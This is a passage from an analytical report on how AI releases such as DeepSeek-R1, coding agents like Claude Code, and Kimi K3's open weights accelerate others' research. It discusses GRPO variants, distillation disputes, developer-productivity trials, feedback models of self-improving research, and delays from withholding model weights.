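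DeepScaleR and Open-RS3 could not have existed in the same form without R1's weights. Even so, a score of 43 per cent on the AIME is far below R1's 80 per cent. These projects showed how cheaply researchers could improve a small model, but they did not improve the best models.

### Improvements to the method

In March 2025 researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, along with the code to run it. DeepSeek had applied its method to Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model and reached 47 per cent on the AIME. DAPO reached 50 per cent from the same starting point in about half as many training steps. This is a good early example of indirect acceleration, because outsiders made a published method more efficient within two months.

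Many other researchers worked on the same formula. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) is about the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Dr. GRPO skips this division, and DAPO discards groups in which the standard deviation is zero because every answer scored the same. The reference list includes several more studies of why GRPO works and what it is equivalent to.

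By 2026 GRPO was a standard point of comparison. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reported a variant that averaged 55.5 per cent on five maths tests with a 1.5-billion-weight model, after a run of just over 11 hours. This was 6 points more than GRPO (plausible range 1.6 to 10.6). It is unclear how many such small improvements would carry over to models hundreds of times larger, where researchers can rarely afford to test them.

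The small R1 models have also stayed in use. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) includes an experiment on the 1.5-billion-weight model that took about 8 chip-hours. Such a model is far behind the best of 2026, but it is cheap to run, and researchers can compare their results with those of others who used the same model.

Companies used GRPO as well. In February 2025 researchers at Meta published SWE-RL, which trained a model to repair software by comparing its changes with the ones programmers had made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41 per cent of a standard set of software problems, a record for a medium-sized model. Meta probably began the project before R1 came out, since the two were published only five weeks apart. It could have taken GRPO from the 2024 paper.

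### How much of this work did R1 cause?

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. The algorithm had been equally efficient since February 2024, so R1's success probably explains much of why GRPO became popular when it did. Many researchers apparently needed to see the algorithm produce a famous model before they adopted it.

Nobody seems to have published a month-by-month count of papers that use GRPO. Like the DuPont mice, the algorithm existed before the event that made it popular, so a jump after January 2025 would suggest that R1 had drawn attention to it. A jump would not show that total research had grown, since many of the new users would otherwise have used PPO or worked on another subject. Nor could the count separate R1's effect from that of o1, which had already persuaded people that reasoning models were worth studying.

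The dates of possible substitutes give a rough idea of how much sooner the work happened. Moonshot's report came out the same week as DeepSeek's, so the main lesson, that simple rewards are enough, would have been public in January even without DeepSeek's. But it would have had a much smaller audience, and nobody could have checked it against open weights.

R1's weights had a longer lead. Alibaba released an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, but it solved only 50 per cent of the AIME problems in DeepSeek's tests. In early March 2025 Alibaba released a finished version that it described as comparable to R1. Without R1, researchers would have waited about six weeks for similar weights if Alibaba had kept to the same schedule, and longer if R1 had pushed Alibaba to finish sooner or publish more. The 1.5-billion-weight model, which mattered most to groups with little money,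 had no close substitute.

R1 therefore seems to have brought outside research on reasoning forward by a few weeks to a few months. Its effect on the leading American laboratories is harder to see, because OpenAI already had o1 and the others had begun their own reasoning models, though they could still learn from what DeepSeek had published. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, in Science News, describes researchers as inspired by the results, especially by the reportedly low cost, and notes that AI companies seldom submit models to peer review.

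### Companies, countries and share prices

R1 depended on other companies' releases. DeepSeek used one of Alibaba's open models in the experiments that led to R1. It built four of the six smaller models on Alibaba's Qwen family and the other two on Meta's Llama. DAPO then combined DeepSeek's method with an Alibaba model. DeepScaleR, from a Berkeley team, started from an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned.

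DeepSeek-R1 let universities study reasoning models, which had looked too expensive for them after o1, but they still lacked the means to compete with the leading labs. DeepSeek advised researchers who wanted to test reinforcement learning from scratch to use large models, and few universities can afford thousands of training steps on a model with 32 billion weights, let alone 671 billion.

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent on 27 January 2025, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need fewer chips. heise online also mentions crisis meetings at competitors. But R1's success could just as well increase demand for chips, because reasoning models use far more computing power to answer each question and more groups now had a reason to train them. The largest American technology companies later increased their spending, so the crash doesn't seem to have slowed data centre construction.

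Bond markets have reacted more consistently. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the economist Daniel Björkegren examined 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds typically rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones. He found no meaningful difference in the reaction to Chinese and other open models. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI differently, but the releases may also have coincided with other news. Bond yields also don't measure how much research took place.

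### OpenAI returns to open weights

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, they reasoned nearly as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial models, and their licence allowed almost any use. Users could also read the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1.

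OpenAI's stated reasons were that open models would give developers more choice, speed up research, and help smaller organisations and poorer countries that couldn't afford other options. It also wanted people around the world to build on AI from the United States, which suggests concern about Chinese models. OpenAI did not attribute the decision to R1, however.

The best evidence linking R1 to OpenAI's decision to release an open model is a remark by Sam Altman. Eleven days after R1 came out, he wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a new strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority. OpenAI announced in March that it would release an open model. R1 may have persuaded the doubters, or it may only have strengthened a view Altman already held. The American government was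 also encouraging open models by the summer, when its AI Action Plan described them as strategically valuable.

In October 2025 Reflection AI, an American start-up that called itself a Western answer to DeepSeek, raised $2 billion from backers including Nvidia. It might have raised less without DeepSeek's success, but some of its investors would presumably have put the money into another AI company instead.

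By the time gpt-oss came out, researchers could already download several strong reasoning models from China. The release gave them an American alternative and may have attracted organisations that distrusted Chinese software, but it changed research less than R1 had.

### What a model's answers are worth

A company that sells access to a model also sells outputs that customers could use for distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* presents the broader term "synthetic data" as preferable, because people now use "distillation" more loosely than in its original sense.

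DeepSeek tested how much distillation helps by improving Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model in two ways. It applied its own reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps and, separately, fine-tuned the model on 800,000 examples from R1.

| Model | 2024 AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on R1's answers | 72.6% |
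| R1 | 79.8% |

Distilling R1 into a smaller model gave a much better result than repeating R1's training on a smaller scale, and DeepSeek found it cheaper. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on, while customers who paid for o1's answers got only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training. The test also covered only short problems with definite answers, and the distilled model did not surpass R1.

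R1 made distillation easier because its weights were open and its reasoning was visible. DeepSeek's licence also lets people use R1's answers to build competing models, whereas American companies' terms of service forbid customers to do this with their models.

### The allegations

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft began looking into whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's output. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected answers from its models despite its restrictions. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000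 to DeepSeek.

These accounts come from competitors with a commercial interest in tighter rules, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, which leading companies apply to their own models. It objects to who used the method in this case and to their doing so without permission. Fudan University (2026) analyzed a White House memo on the dispute and argued that Washington wanted to keep access to advanced AI in line with American interests.

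In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek wrote that V3's pre-training data came from web pages and e-books and that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models at the end of that stage. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used answers from rivals' models in later stages or for other models.

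DeepSeek also tested whether its method depended on copying a reasoning model. It applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-weight maths model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME to 22 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The experiment is good evidence that the method can produce reasoning without examples from o1, but it doesn't show how much R1 itself benefited from the OpenAI text in V3's data.

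If R1 relied heavily on OpenAI's hosted models, some of the credit for R1 and for the research it made possible belongs to those models.

### How much distillation speeds up followers

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts a follower's computing costs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. This is still one of the few numerical estimates of the savings. Other commentators have mostly asked what would happen if distillation stopped.

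Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that answers from the best models are a very efficient way to get a new reasoning model started, but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. He doesn't think losing them would hold Chinese laboratories back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Both are informed opinions unsupported by measurements.

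There are technical reasons to think that distillation is becoming less useful. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that a model trained to imitate another tends to go wrong on long tasks. The imitating model, or student, learns from successful examples, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and small errors add up. As leading models take on tasks lasting hours, copying their answers should recover less of their ability. The student can still score nearly as well on benchmarks, which are what investors see, so the narrowing gap in published scores may overstate how far followers have caught up.

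Some training data now also goes the other way, from Chinese models to American ones. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that pre-trained its own model, Inkling, but began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Sequoia, an investment firm, would like American companies to allow similar use of their models.

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. The strength of open models also makes it harder to claim that a good one must be a copy of Claude or GPT, since its developers had other teachers available. For the same reason, an American company that stopped every unauthorised use of its models would slow its rivals less in 2026 than it would have in January 2025.

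## Coding agents, 2025–2026: tools for AI research sold to everyone

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read a project's files, write code, run it and fix the errors, while a person gives instructions and checks the result. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI sells a rival called Codex, and the code editor Cursor runs agents on other companies' models. Customers can use the leading models behind these agents only as a hosted service.

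Unlike model weights or a published method, a coding agent does part of the work itself, on whatever subject its user chooses. AI research involves a lot of programming, such as preparing data, writing training code and finding out why a run failed, so agents could speed up almost any project in the field, but only when programming is the bottleneck. The extra code also has to become working software that runs experiments, and those experiments have to produce results that other researchers can use.

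### Who uses AI to write code

AI-written code was already common by 2025. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise it and ran the program on more than 30 million batches of code changes by 170,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, which had a modest and shrinking lead over other countries.

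*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has a narrower count, covering 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. It includes between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests (code changes submitted for review before they join a project) a quarter. The share with traces of AI use rose from zero in early 2024 to 17 per cent by the end of the study. The true share is probably higher, because programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. The count presumably also leaves out the private code that companies use to train their best models.

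### Do the tools save time?

The most reliable way to measure whether coding tools speed up work is to choose at random who gets access to them. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three such trials of code completion, an older kind of tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Among 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent.

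Later and more capable tools did worse in a stricter trial. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. After they had described each task and forecast how long it would take, a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, calculated

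effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and got +0.19. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, longer code or smaller pieces of work could not make the tools look better, as they could in a study that counts output.

The programmers expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Using AI was optional even when the random draw allowed it, so they apparently chose a slower way of working without noticing.

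Their projects were a hard test because they averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Much research code is small, new and written for a single paper, so an agent has less to learn and the researcher has less of a head start.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who had returned from the original trial were now 18 per cent faster with AI (between 38 per cent faster and 9 per cent slower). It estimated that the 47 newcomers were 4 per cent faster (between 15 per cent faster and 9 per cent slower). Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have sped up either group.

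METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Leaving out such tasks can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.8 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 4 per cent.

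The real bias is probably smaller, since METR thinks selection affects a minority of developers and tasks. But that selection leaves out the most enthusiastic users, who may be the most relevant to questions about AI research.

METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some low-value work so quick that people start doing it, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project hardly needs.

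These answers may be too high. The median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown among experienced programmers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded.

### Seventeen times the code

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on a task independently and return the result. They used Microsoft and GitHub records to identify when each developer first used each tool. They matched every adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many of the adopter's contemporaries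 were probably using AI privately.

| Output per developer | After adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Batches of code changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished versions published | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step toward something a user can install. Code completion alone follows the same pattern, with more than three times as many lines of code but only 10 per cent more finished versions. In MIT Sloan's article about the study, one economist mentions hearing that developers now do a day's work in minutes. That can be true of writing code even if the product comes out only slightly sooner.

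Demirer and his co-authors explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. With equal weights, which are invented here for illustration, a standard formula of this kind is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 follows from their estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to review, test and publish the code.

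They also looked at four large app marketplaces, where new apps have appeared faster since mid-2025. People used these apps no more in their first three months than they had used earlier ones. Either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that made developers busier than a year earlier. Such factors are unlikely to be the main explanation, because adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption, and the economists tested their method on tools that don't use AI.

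### Reviewers fall behind

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The company paid for the tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

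That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record and with co-workers in the same month, and their preferred estimate is 1.46. They also tried two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools. These gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They think both estimates are too low because the gain grew with developers' experience of the tools, but heavy users may also have been people who were becoming more productive anyway.

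Developers produced 44 per cent more pull requests in code projects created since 2022 and 12 per cent more in older ones, though the increase in older projects could be due to chance. This helps explain why the study's result differs from the slowdown METR found in old and very large projects. It is also mildly encouraging for research, where much of the code is new, but the company's newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may account for some of the difference.

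The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers covered 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Developers did not undo more changes than before, so quality did not drop suddenly, but counting undone changes would miss many faults.

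At the AI organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code as AI use spread, including on code with no trace of AI. Less thorough review is arguably riskier in research than in ordinary software, because a bug in an experiment may just produce a plausible wrong number, whereas someone usually notices and reports a bug in a web page.

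### Agents with a research question

None of these studies measured research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer by giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The answers were not yet online, so the agents could not look them up.

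Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days including an extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, and chips for experiments. The original researchers then graded the two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the twelve colleagues Kirgis had asked for predictions. But they gave up good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would not have helped.

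When one question was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, the agent failed in much the same way. But the study covers only two questions, and its graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. It also tests whether an agent can replace a researcher, whereas most customers use one as an assistant. A doctoral student with good judgement and an agent that does the engineering might achieve much more together than either would alone, but the study doesn't measure that.

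Agents do better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat a human baseline at training small models faster or better. Some research can be scored this way, including many of the small improvements to GRPO that followed R1. Nobody knows how much of the progress at the frontier comes from research that can.

The large samples and randomised trials are therefore all about ordinary software. The evidence on AI research consists of results on two research questions, a count of AI traces in developers' code, and a survey of people's own impressions, which also included academics in other fields. No published trial seems to have randomly given agents to some AI researchers and not others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list a randomised trial of the productivity gains from better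 models among the data they would most like to have.

### What the companies measure about themselves

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

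These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go about 35 per cent faster. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly or considerably speed up the work that people still do.

Anthropic reports larger gains. It says the lines of code each of its engineers adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In an internal poll, its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. But Demirer and his co-authors found a seventeenfold increase in lines of code alongside 30 per cent more finished versions, so an eightfold increase in code could come with a small gain in research. The poll relied on staff's impressions of their own productivity, and the same kind of impression misled METR's programmers.

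OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much the company values agents, although OpenAI didn't give the starting share. OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page safety document.

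All of these figures describe the companies that make the agents, and gains by those companies' own staff are not indirect acceleration. Customers may gain less, because a university group often gets new models later and has far fewer chips to run the experiments that an agent writes.

### When faster research speeds itself up

Better models help people to build still better ones, and some researchers expect this feedback to become explosive. Cunningham and his co-authors ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a developer added no more staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it is

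R × E × 6.5 > 1

R is the return to research: how much algorithms improve, reaching the same capability with less computing, for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. The economists set R at 1 because algorithmic efficiency had been roughly tripling every year while staff and experimental computing also tripled. E is the extra research effort that comes from a model scoring one point higher on Epoch AI's capability index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when computing power, or the efficiency with which a developer uses it, rises about 2.7-fold.

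With R at 1, E has to exceed about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated E from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, though they consider that figure very likely too high. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since Claude Code came out, when the tools gave no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent needed.

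At 9 per cent, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. This raises research effort by about 48 per cent, which in the long run improves efficiency by another 48 per cent. The next round adds 25 per cent, and later rounds keep shrinking, until the original doubling has become nearly a fivefold improvement. Feedback can therefore magnify a release's effect considerably without becoming self-sustaining, though at 15 per cent each round would be as large as the one before.

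The result is sensitive to R, though. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which efficiency has been improving tenfold a year once everything after pre-training is included. If research effort still tripled each year, R would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent estimate of E. But if the productivity gain were twofold instead of the doubtful fourfold, E would be about 4 per cent. OpenAI's much greater use of coding agents would lower R and so raise the threshold, because it means research effort has been growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and expect E to rise as models improve.

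It also assumes that nothing else runs short. Agents may write more experiments than a developer has chips to run, and they may improve only the parts of training that a program can score. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, an agent can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts of progress growth spurts, which end when the unimproved parts limit further progress.

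Another estimate they cite may matter more for outside researchers. Pre-training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that continues, researchers who can afford only small models will gain least from each advance, and their discoveries on those models may matter less to those working at the frontier.

### Cheaper models, bigger bills

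Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of running a model with a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. These estimates are for a fixed level of ability, but customers usually move on to a better model and give it bigger jobs.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests rose about 1.7-fold in the same period, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Some of the increase came from developers who were only beginning to use Claude Code in July. Still, a research group that sets its budget expecting prices to fall may overspend.

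Cheaper computing affects rich and poor groups differently. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an access effect, in which more groups can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every group gets more performance from its existing budget.

Suppose three groups train models every year on fixed budgets. A leading company spends $500 million, a start-up $20 million and a university $1 million. Efficiency triples each year, and each tripling adds about 7.1 points to a model's score, based on Cunningham's figure of 6.5. The leader's first model scores 150, just enough for some useful ability, such as debugging training code unaided.

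| Year | Cost of a score of 150 | Leader | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | 150 | 129 | 110 |
| 3 | $18.5 million | 171 | 151 | 131 |
| 6 | $0.7 million | 193 | 172 | 152 |

Through the access effect, the start-up gains the ability in year 3 and the university gains it in year 6. By then, the performance effect has taken the leader 43 points further. The start-up stays 21 points behind, or about three years, however cheap computing becomes. It could catch up by increasing its budget faster than the leader or by learning from the leader's models, for instance by distillation. If efficiency improves faster at large scale, as the estimate for pre-training suggests, the gap would widen.

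The university doesn't have to wait six years to use the ability, because it can pay the leader for hosted access on the first day. This is the strongest reason to think that selling agents speeds up outside research. A small group gets the leader's newest engineering skills for far less than it would cost to train its own model. The group still has to choose the right question and find chips for its experiments.

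Selling coding agents also helps the seller. In an extended version of Cunningham's model, revenue from better models pays for more chips and data, which improve the next model. Customers who use the leader's tools to catch up may therefore be paying for it to move further ahead.

### If one company stopped selling

Customers change agents easily. The company that He and colleagues studied started using Cursor in February 2025 and dropped it a year later, after Claude Code had replaced it. If Anthropic had kept Claude Code for its own staff, most of its customers would probably have bought Codex or another agent and lost only the difference in quality. The loss would have been larger in early 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were using Cursor mainly with Anthropic's models. Customers would also lose more if a company withheld an agent that no other company could make, but none of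 the productivity studies tested such an agent.

The 1.46-fold gain in pull requests and the 30 per cent increase in finished versions therefore measure how much agents help their users, compared with having no agent or an older tool. They are much too large as estimates of how much any one company's decision to sell an agent adds to research by others.

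## Kimi K3, 2026: who is delayed when a model is withheld

Unlike customers of a coding agent, researchers who need a model's weights may wait months for a replacement, and poorer groups usually wait longer than rich ones. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which almost anyone may download, though few can run the model. How much it sped up other people's research depends on who would have found an equally good model without it, and how soon.

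### A model too big for most laboratories

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weights model. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5. However, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that it was far behind the leading models in an independent British test of hacking skills.

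At first K3 ran only on Moonshot's servers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that within three days the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set, along with a 47-page technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, but not the complete training data.

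K3's licence is stricter than R1's. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, a business that sells access to AI models and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. The licence also has a branding rule for companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Neither rule affects a university experimenting on the model.

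The hardware needed to run Kimi K3 limits who can work with it. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the weights as 1.56 terabytes, so holding them would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot recommends a linked cluster of at least 64 chips, which would cost about $1.3 million at $20,000 a chip. Renting 64 chips at $2 an hour each, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, would cost about $3,000 a day, and newer chips cost more. A university group might pay for a few days of tests, but probably not for months of further training.

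Hosting companies were the first to build on K3. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven of them offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that opening the weights lets a developer draw on computing power that other companies have paid for. For most researchers, then, the release meant more places to rent the same model, usually at the same price, because only those with a large cluster could examine its internals.

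### How long each group waits

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models such delays mathematically. It focuses on misuse, so its two main groups are skilled attackers and the people who defend computer systems. When a developer withholds a model's weights, each group looks for an equivalent model. It might train its own, distil a hosted one, steal weights or wait for a rival developer's release.

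The model assumes that a group still looking has the same chance of success every week, however long it has already looked. If λ is its rate of success per year, then

chance of still having no substitute after t years = e^(−λt)

The average wait is the area under this curve, which is 1/λ. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

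Let q be the amount that the withheld model would add to what a group can do. If the developer releases the weights, the group gains q immediately. If it doesn't, the group has q after t years only if it has found a substitute by then, so its expected gain is q × (1 − e^(−λt)). The release accounts for the difference:

capability due to the release after t years = q × e^(−λt)

The table gives this as a share of q.

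| Time since release | Attackers (λ = 0.95) | Defenders (λ = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 62% | 70% |
| One year | 39% | 50% |
| Two years | 15% | 25% |
| Three years | 6% | 12% |

After one year, the release still accounts for half of defenders' gains from the model, but only 39 per cent of attackers'. Withholding the model would delay defenders more than attackers, because defenders are slower to find a substitute.

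This ranking can change if the model is more useful to one side. In his main example, Commey sets q at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, the release adds more to attackers' abilities for about the first seven months. After that, it adds more to defenders' abilities, because by then so many attackers would have found a substitute.

Commey chose all these values for illustration, and he lists the time that attackers and defenders actually need among the quantities nobody has measured. The lead in the formula is also only temporary. The total gain over all future dates is q/λ, the same as having the full benefit for the length of the average wait. The equations leave out anything a group discovers during its head start and any later work that builds on the discovery.

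### Research groups instead of attackers

The same formula can describe any groups that would find substitutes at different speeds, including research groups. The example below adapts Commey's model and uses invented numbers. Suppose a well-funded company without a leading model of its own would need four months on average to get something as good as K3, while a university group would need 18 months because it can't train such a model and has to wait for someone else to release one openly.

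| | Well-funded company | University group |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 3 | 0.67 |
| Average wait | 4 months | 18 months |
| Share of gain due to the release after six months | 22% | 72% |
| Share of gain due to the release after one year | 5% | 51% |

Commey weighs attackers' gains against defenders' because the two groups oppose each other. Research groups can use each other's results, so their gains add up, and all work that improves AI capability counts as indirect acceleration.

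As with LLaMA, the leading laboratories already had better models, so q is close to zero for them, whatever the wait.

A university group can't use K3 as soon as it can download it, so Commey adds a delay between the release and the date when a group can start using the model. If the university group needs six months to find the money and the chips, it gets no benefit from the release during that time. After that, the percentages in the table apply. The total benefit falls from 18 months' use of the model to about 13. The loss is a little less than six months because the group might have found a substitute during the delay anyway.

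The model also assumes that groups find substitutes independently, which is more accurate for attackers than for universities. Most university groups are waiting for another developer to open a comparable AI model, and when one does, they all have a substitute on the same day. Their average wait could still be 18 months, but in any particular case either all of them gain a long head start or none do.

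On these assumptions, university groups gain the most time, while the companies that can afford to train large models gain only four months. A release like K3 would therefore do more to change who does AI research than to speed up the arrival of the most advanced systems. It could speed up those systems more if outsiders used their extra time to find methods that work at any scale, as the Stanford researchers did with FlashAttention.

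### A gap that depends on earlier releases

Real waits should be related to how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI has put the gap at about four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the gap only for hacking and related skills. According to Commey, it reported in July 2026 that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

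If the average wait for a substitute were four to seven months, λ would be between 1.7 and 3. A release would account for 5 to 18 per cent of the gain after one year, compared with 39 and 50 per cent under Commey's rates. This would suggest that withholding a model has much less effect than his example implies.

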